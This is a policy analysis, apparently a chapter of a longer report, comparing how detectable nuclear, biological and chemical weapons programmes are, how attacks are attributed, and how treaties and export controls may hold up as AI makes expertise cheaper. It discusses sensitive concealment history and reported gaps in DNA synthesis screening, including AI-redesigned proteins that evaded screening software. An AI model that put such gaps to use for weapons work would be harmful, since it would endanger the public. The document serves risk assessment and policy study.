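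Forecasters disagree widely about how likely a genetically engineered pandemic, if one happened, would be to reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculates this chance using forecasts from a tournament on existential risk. It is 0.2% based on the forecasts of superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, and 3.9% based on those of specialists in the field. Anyone ranking the weapons by their chance of ending humanity has to choose between these estimates, and no past case shows which is closer.

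## How visible weapons programmes are, and how attacks are traced

Governments need to detect a weapons programme to stop it, and to identify an attacker to punish them. Nuclear programmes are usually easier to find than biological ones, with chemical programmes somewhere in between. This gives analysts another reason, besides the shortage of fissile material, to rank new nuclear weapons lower as an AI risk. History supports this order, but the gap is narrower than people tend to assume. Several states hid large nuclear projects for years, and defectors, spies or stolen files often exposed them.

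### The traces each kind of programme leaves

Most signs of a nuclear programme come from producing fissile material. A reactor gives off so much heat that it needs a cooling system and a supply of water. Enrichment requires specialised equipment that few companies make, and intelligence agencies watch for unusual orders. Both kinds of site are usually large enough to appear in satellite images. Work with uranium also scatters microscopic particles, which inspectors collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Baute (2004), in *Timeline IRAQ*, calls the analysis of these swipe samples one of the most effective tools in nuclear inspection. The particles last a long time. Arms Control Today (2025) reports that samples taken at a Syrian site in 2024 still contained them, 17 years after Israel bombed the reactor linked to the site.

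The later stages are much harder to see. Allison and Herzog point out that a state can assemble a weapon in small laboratories or scattered buildings, which is why monitoring has long concentrated on fissile material. A state that already has the material, or a group that steals it, leaves far fewer signs to detect. Enrichment has also become less visible, because modern centrifuge plants are smaller and use much less electricity than the plants of the 1940s.

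A biological programme can fit inside an ordinary laboratory. Vaccine makers, hospitals and weapons scientists use much the same equipment, and most of the agents occur in nature, so an inspector who finds a dangerous organism still has to establish why it is there. Chemical programmes leave more evidence because they have to buy precursors in bulk and their products can linger in soil for months or years, although a nerve agent plant can look a lot like a pesticide factory.

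Aum Shinrikyo worked on chemical and biological weapons in the same years, which allows a rough comparison. In late 1994 Japanese police found traces of sarin in soil near the cult's compound, and a newspaper reported this on New Year's Day 1995, eleven weeks before the subway attack. The cult had also sprayed anthrax from the roof of its Tokyo building in 1993. Neighbours complained about the smell, but the strain was harmless and made nobody ill, so nobody recognised the spraying as an attack until after the arrests of 1995.

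### How long states kept their secrets

| Programme | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | About 10 years, to 1991 | Inspections after a lost war, with help from foreign intelligence |
| South Africa, nuclear | Through the 1980s, to 1993 | The government's own announcement |
| Syria, reactor | About 6 years, to 2007 | Photographs from inside the building |
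| Iran, Fordow enrichment plant | 2 to 4 years from foreign intelligence, 5 to 7 from the public | Long surveillance by several agencies |
| Iran, Varamin conversion plant | About 22 years before the IAEA opened an investigation | New information, then uranium particles |
| Soviet Union, Biopreparat | About 15 years, to 1989 | A senior scientist's defection |
| Iraq, biological | About 10 years, to 1995 | Import records, then an official's defection |

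Iraq allows the fairest comparison of how visible nuclear and biological programmes are, because it hid both from inspectors with similar powers. Before 1991 the IAEA visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, twice a year. The areas it inspected made up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), and much of the secret work went on in the other buildings. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate that Iraq employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, spent perhaps $5–10 billion, and was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The inspectors missed all this until Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them far wider access.

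Inspectors then uncovered the outline of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme within months. On their first visit, in May 1991, they noticed that a site called Tarmiya had a far larger electricity supply than it needed for making transformers, its declared purpose. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqi crews digging up large metal discs outside Tuwaitha as soon as the team had left. The next team chased and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment. In July, Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium. In September, acting on intelligence, inspectors seized documents on the weapons project from two buildings in Baghdad.

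Iraq concealed its biological weapons programme, which began in earnest around 1985, through four years of UN inspections. It presented its main production plant as an animal feed factory, and inspectors who visited the plant could not prove otherwise. They eventually learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. It admitted filling weapons with them only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled the country in August.

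Inspectors therefore needed months to expose the nuclear programme and years to expose the biological one. Experience may explain some of the difference. Thorne notes that the IAEA's inspectors had worked together before, while the UN's new missile and chemical teams had to organise from scratch. But biological inspectors could not have found any evidence as revealing as a greatly oversized power supply.

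Biopreparat shows how large a biological programme can grow unnoticed. The Soviet Union set it up under a civilian cover in the mid-1970s, soon after signing the treaty that bans such weapons. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979 made Western governments suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), he revealed that the Soviet effort was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The public had to wait more than three years after he arrived for his first interview, published in The Spectator (1993).

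South Africa got further in secret than any of the other states. It built seven nuclear devices and dismantled them by 1991, according to SIPRI (2023), but this was confirmed only when the government announced it in 1993. Foreign governments had suspected a weapons programme since at least 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed preparations for a test, but inspectors had no general right to inspect South Africa's nuclear facilities until it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

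These cases are a biased sample because they include only programmes that were discovered. Nobody can count the programmes that ended unnoticed, but there are probably more of them in biology, where a state that abandons a weapons programme can clean the laboratory and go back to making vaccines.

### Spies, sensors and false alarms

Syria's reactor showed few of the usual outward signs, and American officials described in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) how slowly the evidence built up. They traced Syria's nuclear cooperation with North Korea to about 1997 and the start of construction to 2001. A tip about the region led analysts to search satellite images, where they spotted a large building near the Euphrates in 2005 or 2006. Syria had disguised the building's outline, and no large power supply or cooling system was visible from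 above. In spring 2007 the officials obtained dozens of handheld photographs, some taken inside the building, and matched its windows and ducts to the satellite images. Israel bombed the reactor that September.

The IAEA took much longer to settle the matter. In 2011 it said the building was "very likely" a reactor, but it could not confirm this until after the fall of Bashar al-Assad, whose government had refused to answer its questions fully. In July 2026 the new government told inspectors about another hidden site. *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) reports that they found about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods. The inspectors had to tear down walls to reach it, according to *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (ABC News, 2026). Syria had therefore kept the fuel hidden for almost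 19 years after losing the reactor.

Sensors have sometimes contributed more to detection. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a specialist blog, cites reporting that American intelligence already suspected Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz from satellite images and purchasing data before August 2002, when an Iranian exile group made the revelation for which it often gets credit. The United States had already given the IAEA the site's coordinates. At Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, the first clue was a battery of anti-aircraft weapons that Iran moved there in 2006. Ghosh's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* reports that the CIA's director later said the agency had known about the plant for three years before the public did.

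Uncovering Iran's older nuclear sites took both espionage and environmental sampling. In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took 55,000 pages and 183 discs from Iran's nuclear archive, according to FDD (2019), an American think tank critical of Iran. In 2019 the IAEA began investigating four undeclared sites, and it found man-made uranium particles at three of them. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, explain that Iran had cleaned the fourth so thoroughly in 2003 and 2004 that sampling was impossible. One of the other three, a small uranium plant at Varamin, opened in 1997 and closed by 2004, but inspectors did not reach it until 2020, so the particles proved what Iran had done there far too late to stop it.

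Human sources can also be wrong, or lie. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States relied on a defector, code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. He later admitted inventing them. The IAEA told the Security Council in March 2003 that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and it was right. Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, argues that four years without inspections had led governments to rely on worst-case guesses. He found satellite images useful for planning visits but "far from sufficient" to show whether nuclear work was going on. Inspectors can disprove a claim about a fixed site much more easily than one about a mobile laboratory. According to a United Nations document, one team looked for a suspected underground reactor and found no underground facility of any kind.

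Inspectors need access, and Iran has denied them most of it since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The day before the bombing, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency had also been unable to check Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium for more than a year, four Western governments complained in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Even in a country watched as closely as Iran, the advantage of nuclear over biological and chemical detection depends on cooperation that the government can withdraw.

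### How detection gives time to intervene

The longer a programme takes, the more chances others have to discover it. If the chance of discovery is the same every year:

chance of staying secret = (1 − yearly chance of discovery)^years

With a 10% yearly chance of discovery, a ten-year programme has a 35% chance of staying secret to the end. AI would raise that chance by speeding up the work, even if it gave no help with concealment. In the earlier example, AI cut a ten-year programme to 8.2 years if the work was mostly physical and to 2.8 years if it was mostly knowledge-based. At the same yearly risk, the chance of staying secret would be 42% for the physical programme and 74% for the knowledge-based one. A biological programme would probably also face a lower yearly risk of discovery, which would widen the gap.

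In practice, the risk of detection jumps when construction starts or a programme makes a large purchase, and some programmes have hardly any such moments. The formula still shows why slow, physical work protects everyone else. It delays the programme and gives others more time to detect it.

Discovery is useful only if someone can act on it. After obtaining conclusive photographs of the Syrian reactor, Israel had a few months to bomb it before it could start up and an attack would risk spreading radioactive material. After Fordow was exposed in 2009, Iran had to place it under IAEA inspection. North Korea is the main case in which early discovery didn't prevent a weapon. Inspectors found discrepancies in its plutonium declarations in 1992, and governments spent years negotiating and imposing sanctions. But its neighbours had no way of stopping the programme that they were willing to use,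 and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

Authorities might get a few weeks' warning of a small group developing biological weapons, or none at all. Police would be more likely to find such a group through an informer or a suspicious order than through signs of the work. Mistaken interventions can also kill people. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, partly because of a soil sample that officials linked to nerve agents. Outside experts have largely rejected that evidence.

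### Tracing an attack

After a nuclear explosion, the first clue would be how the weapon arrived. Early-warning satellites and radars can track a missile back to its launch site. If someone had smuggled in the device, scientists would have to analyse the debris, which is known as nuclear forensics. They could learn what material the bomb contained and something about its design, then compare the results with samples and records from known sources. There would be few suspects, because only about twenty countries hold significant amounts of weapons-usable material.

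Investigators can trace material only if they have reference data to compare it with, and states guard that data closely. A match also identifies only whoever made the material, who may have lost it to a thief years before. Investigators can struggle even with intact material and a cooperative government. When Syria opened its hidden uranium store to the IAEA, inspectors could handle the fuel rods themselves, yet in September Britain was still waiting to hear where the material came from, according to the UK government's statement *Syria* (2026). Leaders would want an answer within days of an attack.

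The FBI took almost seven years to conclude who had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, although in some ways the case was easy. The attack was clearly deliberate, and within weeks scientists identified the strain, which American laboratories used in research. For a long time the FBI focused on a scientist named Steven Hatfill, who was innocent and received a settlement worth $5.8 million. In 2008 it concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army anthrax researcher, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. The genetic evidence pointed to a flask in his care, but other people had access to it. A National Academies committee found in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

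Investigators of a contagious disease outbreak would first have to realise it was an attack. In 1984 followers of an Indian guru contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials blamed careless food handling. The truth came out a year later, when the guru fell out with his deputies and publicly accused them.

Chemical attacks are easier to recognise and often easier to trace, since victims fall ill at once and in one place. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, a nerve agent that the Soviet Union developed, and the British government accused Russia eight days after the attack. By September, police had used camera footage and travel records to charge two men, whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence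 officers. Russia denies involvement.

In Syria, politics and limited access to the sites of chemical attacks held investigators back more than the chemical analysis did. UN inspectors confirmed within four weeks that someone had used sarin against Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, in August 2013, but they had no authority to say who. A later UN inquiry blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack in 2017, partly because impurities in the agent matched the government's own stock. Russia then vetoed the inquiry's renewal. The OPCW began naming perpetrators itself, but did not blame Syria for a chlorine attack of April 2018 until January 2023.

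### Whom attribution deters

In the expected-harm formula, detection mainly lowers the chance of success, while attribution lowers the number of attempts. A government has territory, leaders and an economy that others can strike or sanction, so the prospect of being identified gives it a strong reason not to attack. The same prospect discourages it from secretly giving a nuclear weapon to terrorists. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2013 that a government would be foolish to expect to stay anonymous, because so few states have the nuclear material and so few terrorist groups have a state sponsor.

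Deterrence fails if the attacker expects to escape serious punishment even after being identified. Syria gave up its declared chemical stockpile in 2013 under threat of American strikes, then went on using chemical weapons while Russia protected it at the UN. Russia used a nerve agent in Salisbury that was bound to implicate it. More than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats in response, which the Kremlin had presumably been willing to accept. A nuclear attack would bring a far harsher response, so these cases probably understate how much attribution deters nuclear use.

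Attribution deters much less when the attacker wants the credit, expects to die or has nothing to lose. A group with no territory offers little to retaliate against. An individual such as the anthrax sender might still fear prison, but a seven-year investigation that starts with the wrong man does little to strengthen that fear. Detection before an attack is therefore most valuable against the actors whom retaliation deters least. In biology, they are also the hardest to detect.

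### What AI may add to detection

AI can help detection most where there is more data than people can read. Allison and Herzog, who model the race between concealment and detection, describe several current uses. Intelligence agencies use software to look for suspicious patterns in trade, finance and shipping records. The organisation that monitors for nuclear tests uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, and the IAEA is applying AI to remote monitoring and inspections. Systems that combine heat images with AI have shown early promise in finding nuclear sites, but states disguise the signs, and the software cannot yet find such sites reliably by itself.

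The older cases suggest what such tools could change. An automated search might have picked out the Syrian building sooner, because analysts did not know where to look until 2005. It probably would not have shown what the building was for, since experts could not tell from the same images. The tools would have had a better chance with Iraq's purchases of bacterial nutrients, because the orders sat in suppliers' files for years before anyone added them up, and software is good at matching scattered records.

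In biology, AI may help defenders more after a release than before one. It could help health agencies notice an unusual outbreak earlier, giving them time to respond even if they never found the attacker. Researchers have also trained models to predict which laboratory designed a piece of engineered DNA, mostly on sequences that scientists had shared openly. Such a model would have helped little with the 2001 anthrax letters, because they contained an ordinary research strain.

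Allison and Herzog also worry that detection may improve more slowly than concealment. Governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after a crisis, as when they strengthened inspections after discovering Iraq's programme in 1991. Promising software can wait years while agencies test it and member states argue over secrecy and sovereignty, but anyone trying to hide a programme can use the latest commercial model as soon as it comes out.

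## How strong the treaties and controls are

Inspectors can use better detection tools only where they have a right to inspect, which usually comes from a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) relies on the IAEA for inspections, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has its own inspectorate, the OPCW. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors. Nearly every country belongs to all three treaties, so they differ much more in verification and enforcement than in membership.

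| | Nuclear (NPT) | Biological (BWC) | Chemical (CWC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1970 | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members | 191, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 | 189 in 2025 | 193 |
| Notable absentees | India, Israel, Pakistan | Israel; Egypt and Syria signed but had not ratified by the end of 2025 | Egypt, North Korea; Israel signed but has not ratified |
| What it bans | Nuclear weapons for all members except Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States | Developing, making, acquiring or stockpiling biological weapons | The same for chemical weapons, and their use |
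| Inspectors | IAEA | None | OPCW |
| Staff and yearly budget | About 2,500 staff and over €400 million, for all the IAEA's work | A support unit with a handful of staff; roughly $2 million, including meetings | About 500 staff; €82.9 million in 2026 |
| Enforcement | The IAEA's board can report a state to the UN Security Council | A member can complain to the Security Council | Members can suspend a state's rights and refer it to the UN |
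| Main violations | The IAEA's board has found Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria in breach of inspection agreements | The Soviet Union, and South Africa under apartheid | Syria; also Russia, according to Britain and its allies |

The NPT has probably helped to keep the number of nuclear states low. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances and the cost of a nuclear programme are also part of the reason. But the treaty has large gaps. Four of the nine nuclear states are outside it or have announced their withdrawal. Members may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, which can lawfully bring them close to being able to build a bomb. Enforcement depends on the Security Council, where the five nuclear states recognised by the treaty each have a veto.

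The CWC has the most complete ban, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, under OPCW supervision. For 2026, the OPCW budgeted about 40% of its spending for verification and planned 210 inspections of industrial sites (OPCW, 2025). Several thousand plants are open to inspection, so most will not be inspected in any one year. Thirty-two members were behind with their payments. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, but none has done so.

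Penalties under the CWC have been mild. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, years after its government had used sarin and chlorine. In July 2026, with a new government in Damascus, the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a decision, co-sponsored by 66 countries, on restoring those rights, according to the Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026).

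### Why the biological treaty has no inspectorate

Governments negotiated the BWC quickly, at a time when they considered biological weapons unreliable on the battlefield. The United States had already given up its own in 1969. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections on its territory, and Western governments decided that a ban without inspections was better than none. By the time governments finished the CWC two decades later, the Cold War was over and Moscow had dropped its objection to inspections.

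Biological work is also harder to inspect than nuclear work, because finding a dangerous organism proves little by itself. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* calls biological tools "a near-ideal example of dual-use technology".

In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add a legally binding protocol that would require them to declare relevant facilities and accept site visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing company secrets and American biodefence work, and the talks collapsed. The concern about catching cheats was reasonable, since UN inspectors with far wider powers had needed four years to expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. But they did so partly by using suppliers' records, which a permanent inspectorate could collect routinely. An inspectorate would do much less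 against small groups, because inspectors mostly visit facilities that governments have declared.

For now, members of the Biological Weapons Convention who suspect a violation have few options. They can call a meeting or complain to the Security Council, as Russia did in 2022 with claims about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. The Council voted down Russia's request for an investigation. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but has to assemble a team each time. Members are supposed to declare relevant laboratories and outbreaks every year, on forms that have not changed since 2011, according to a United Nations briefing.

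### The talks to strengthen it

In 2022 the BWC's members set up a working group to try again. According to UNODA, its mandate allows it to consider legally binding measures. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily account of the talks in August, shows that the group is close to agreement but could still easily fail. By the support unit's count, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, some of it only informally. All of this is provisional, so no government has to stand by any of it if the group fails to agree on the whole report.

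The group works by consensus, and Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. In August others objected too, including the United States, which questioned wording about "legally binding" verification and opposed letting donors outside the treaty's membership, such as the EU, pay into a fund for cooperation. The oldest dispute is over trade. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some members want easier access to materials and technology for peaceful work, while others want to keep their right to refuse sales that might contribute to a weapon.

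Even if the talks succeed, the treaty will still have no inspectors. The draft would create a body to advise on science, another to promote peaceful cooperation, and a new working group to continue discussing verification. The scientific body might matter most for AI. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, cited recent reports when he opened the August session that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. The treaty currently has no standing group of experts to assess such work.

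The group's final session opened on 7 December 2026, giving it five days to finish before it reports to a review conference in 2027. In a message to delegates, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI and biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

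That warning is plausible, because members have recently struggled to agree on much smaller matters. At their annual meeting in December 2025, they could not adopt a programme of work or rules of procedure. The *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025) shows that they closed the three-day meeting on its first day.

### Controls on materials and equipment

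Governments also restrict what people can buy. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to pass laws that keep nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the materials for them, away from non-state actors. How well these restrictions work depends on the item and how many sellers it has.

Nuclear controls are the oldest and strictest. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. They agreed to sell listed nuclear items only to countries that accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities, and to license exports of many dual-use goods, such as specialised machine tools. The rules are voluntary, and each government enforces them through its own law. Members have also relaxed them, most clearly in 2008, when they exempted India. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan evaded the rules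 by having centrifuge parts made in countries with weak controls, and sold the parts to Libya. Still, his customers paid a great deal and waited for years, and Libya never enriched uranium on a useful scale.

The CWC sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin, and each country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. The rules are strictest for Schedule 1 and lightest for Schedule 3. Forty-two countries and the EU also coordinate their export licences for chemical and biological goods through the Australia Group, an informal body.

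A new chemical weapon would be illegal under the CWC even if it were unlisted, but customs officers and inspectors work largely from the lists, which cannot include chemicals nobody has thought of. Members added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, the year after the Salisbury attack. In 2022 researchers at an American company reported that drug-discovery software had generated thousands of potentially toxic molecules, many of them unlisted. AI could widen the gap between what is illegal and what officials look for.

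In biology, the closest equivalent is DNA synthesis screening. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is, and many do so voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that requires screening, are thought to supply about 80% of the market. Other companies may screen poorly or not at all, and competing companies have no shared system for warning one another about suspicious customers. Laboratories can also buy machines to make short pieces of DNA themselves.

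Tests have confirmed these gaps. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 filled the order. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft found that screening software missed many versions of dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. The developers updated their software, which then caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. This was a good result, but the researchers had warned the companies before publishing.

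A DNA company that doesn't screen its orders may not be breaking any law, whereas a nuclear exporter that skips the required checks commits a crime almost everywhere. In 2024 the United States made screening a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would require sellers to screen. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed making screening mandatory in December 2025.

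### The 2026 review conference

The nuclear regime is the strongest of the three on paper, but the 2026 NPT review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document. Diplomats from 130 states met in New York from 27 April to 22 May for the review, which takes place roughly every five years. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran refused to accept it, and also objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

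The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the text to a decision, and said that no single state had blocked it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also treats the Iran conflict as the main cause, but adds that Russia, China and Iran then rejected even an agreement on procedure. Under the NPT, most members give up nuclear weapons in return for a promise by the five recognised nuclear states to pursue disarmament. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, argue that the deeper problem is that the five have stopped keeping that promise. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and China has added about a hundred warheads a year since 2023.

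Early drafts also dealt with AI. According to Elbahtimy's analysis of the drafts, *One Day To Go* (2026), the second revision called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapons. The third replaced this with a general reference to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) confirms that the final draft no longer contained the human-control wording or proposals to reduce the risk of interference with command systems.

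The human-control wording had broad support at first, including from Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea and Switzerland, but Russia called it unnecessary. The UN General Assembly had adopted a resolution on the subject only months earlier. Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear states as a group want to keep the issue as a bargaining chip. They may be right, but Russia is the only nuclear state whose objection they describe.

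The deletion is a setback for efforts to prevent an accidental nuclear war, but it has little to do with proliferation.

The NPT remains in force. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, reminded members after the conference that their legal obligations had not changed, and they will meet for another review in 2031. A failed review conference does not by itself end inspectors' access to any site, so this failure probably did less immediate damage than the loss of access in Iran.

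### The war on Iran

The IAEA had planned to visit Iran's newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, Al-Monitor reported. Iran was already keeping inspectors out of the sites bombed that month when Israel and the United States went to war with it again on 28 February 2026. Nuclear facilities were targets in the second war too, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In the quarter before its November 2026 board meeting, the agency inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

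The greatest worry is Iran's highly enriched uranium. Before the first attack, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg enriched to 60%. That amount contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. The strikes wrecked the known enrichment plants, which made it harder for Iran to produce more, but Iran has not said what happened to its existing stock.

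The Security Council forced Iraq to admit inspectors after 1991 but has not done the same with Iran. Western governments restored UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025, though Russia and China rejected the move. The IAEA's director general has repeatedly said that there is no technical reason his inspectors cannot return.

The war may also change whether other governments want nuclear weapons. Sethi and Samudra expect non-nuclear states to rethink their security when nuclear states attack countries without such weapons. Iran was bombed while it was still in the treaty, whereas North Korea left the treaty, built a nuclear weapon and was not bombed. But a government could also conclude that seeking a weapon is dangerous, since Iran's long, visible progress toward one brought on an attack before it had a weapon.

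So far this is mostly prediction. Interest in nuclear weapons was already strong in some places before the 2026 war. A 2025 poll found that about three-quarters of South Koreans wanted their country to have them. Some governments have turned to allies instead. Shortly before the review conference, France announced closer nuclear cooperation with eight European partners, which may reduce their need for their own weapons. But a government that decided to build a bomb after watching Iran would have strong reasons to work quickly and secretly, and AI might help it do both.

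### Whether strong controls still work when knowledge is cheap

AI may not simply make treaties and export controls obsolete, even though they developed when expertise was scarce. In the earlier example with invented numbers, AI raised an actor's chance of mastering the necessary knowledge from 0.05 to 0.5. Suppose the actor's chance of getting the material is 0.3 under weak controls and 0.03 under strict ones.

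| | Chance of success, weak controls | Chance of success, strict controls | Reduction from strict controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.015 | 0.0015 | 0.0135 |
| With AI | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.135 |

Once AI has made the knowledge easy to get, strict controls prevent ten times as much risk, so they become more valuable. But the remaining risk also grows tenfold, which makes the actor just as likely to succeed under strict controls with AI as under weak controls without it. To keep the risk at its old level, a government would have to tighten the controls further.

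The nuclear regime has an advantage because its most important controls apply to material. Its controls that work by delaying a state are more vulnerable. Export controls, for example, delay a state until it learns to make the restricted parts itself, and AI could shorten that delay. For a state that already has enriched uranium and has shut out the inspectors, the remaining barriers are mostly political.

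How well the treaty and controls on biological weapons hold up against AI depends on why so few people have used these weapons. CBW Events gives the treaty a major part of the credit for preventing their spread. If governments avoided them because they came to see them as shameful, AI changes little for states. But if the main barrier was that the weapons were hard to make and unreliable, AI weakens it, and there are few controls on materials to back it up. The Soviet Union built its largest biological weapons programme after signing the treaty, so the ban alone cannot have been enough. The treaty was also never likely to deter terrorists.

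AI companies now do some of the checking that inspectors cannot. In September 2026 Anthropic published its first documented cases of misuse that could support biological weapons development. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the company judged users' intentions partly by their country, the credibility of their institution and whether they hid their identity. The difficulty of judging intent has also held back biological inspections for fifty years. In one case Anthropic's classifiers let the model answer because the user's research was explicitly about making a pathogen weaker. Companies also cannot monitor what people do with an open model on their own computers.

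## Who gains most from AI help: states or non-state actors

In the novice model, AI gives dangerous skills to people who lack them, so the main concern is weapons a small group could make, which are biological and chemical ones. AI companies' weapons thresholds fit this model because they mainly concern individuals and small groups. In the state model, AI mostly helps those who already have money, facilities and trained staff, so the concern is government weapons programmes of every kind, including nuclear ones. Treaties and export controls fit this model because they mainly restrain governments.

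### The novice model

*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing risks from advanced AI, takes the reasoning behind the novice model from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. In his account, few people, if any, both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, but AI could give those who want to use one the skills to make it.

Some invented numbers show why this worries people. In a country of 100 million adults, suppose that 1 in 10,000 has the skills and that 100 people want to kill on a mass scale. If those 100 are as likely as anyone else to have the skills, the expected number of capable attackers is 0.01. If AI gave the skills to 1 adult in 100, the expected number would rise to 1, even if no more people wanted to kill. Karnofsky assumes that people who spend years training in biology rarely want to kill, which would put the starting number below 0.01 and make the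 relative increase even larger.

Much of the writing on AI and terrorism follows this model. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in October 2026, makes nine predictions about how the first major attack may happen, covering cyber, biological and chemical attacks but not nuclear ones. In separate work on AI and biology, the Belfer Center says the most immediate misuse risk is lower barriers for inexperienced people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says models can now give advice in real time by video, which may convey some of the practical skill that written instructions leave out. The largest laboratory trial found little measurable gain for novices, but it used models from 2025.

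### The state model and the people in between

The experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed mostly thought that states with strong technical expertise and resources would gain the most from AI. Many said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions is probably unable to use the answers. That was a fair point about the models of 2025, but it becomes weaker as models make fewer mistakes and get better at helping users correct their own mistakes.

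States also have difficulty using AI. Bajema and Zarka point out that AI specialists and weapons scientists rarely work in the same team, and that bureaucracy can slow or ruin an ambitious project. The people running a programme may also see little reason to replace methods that already work well.

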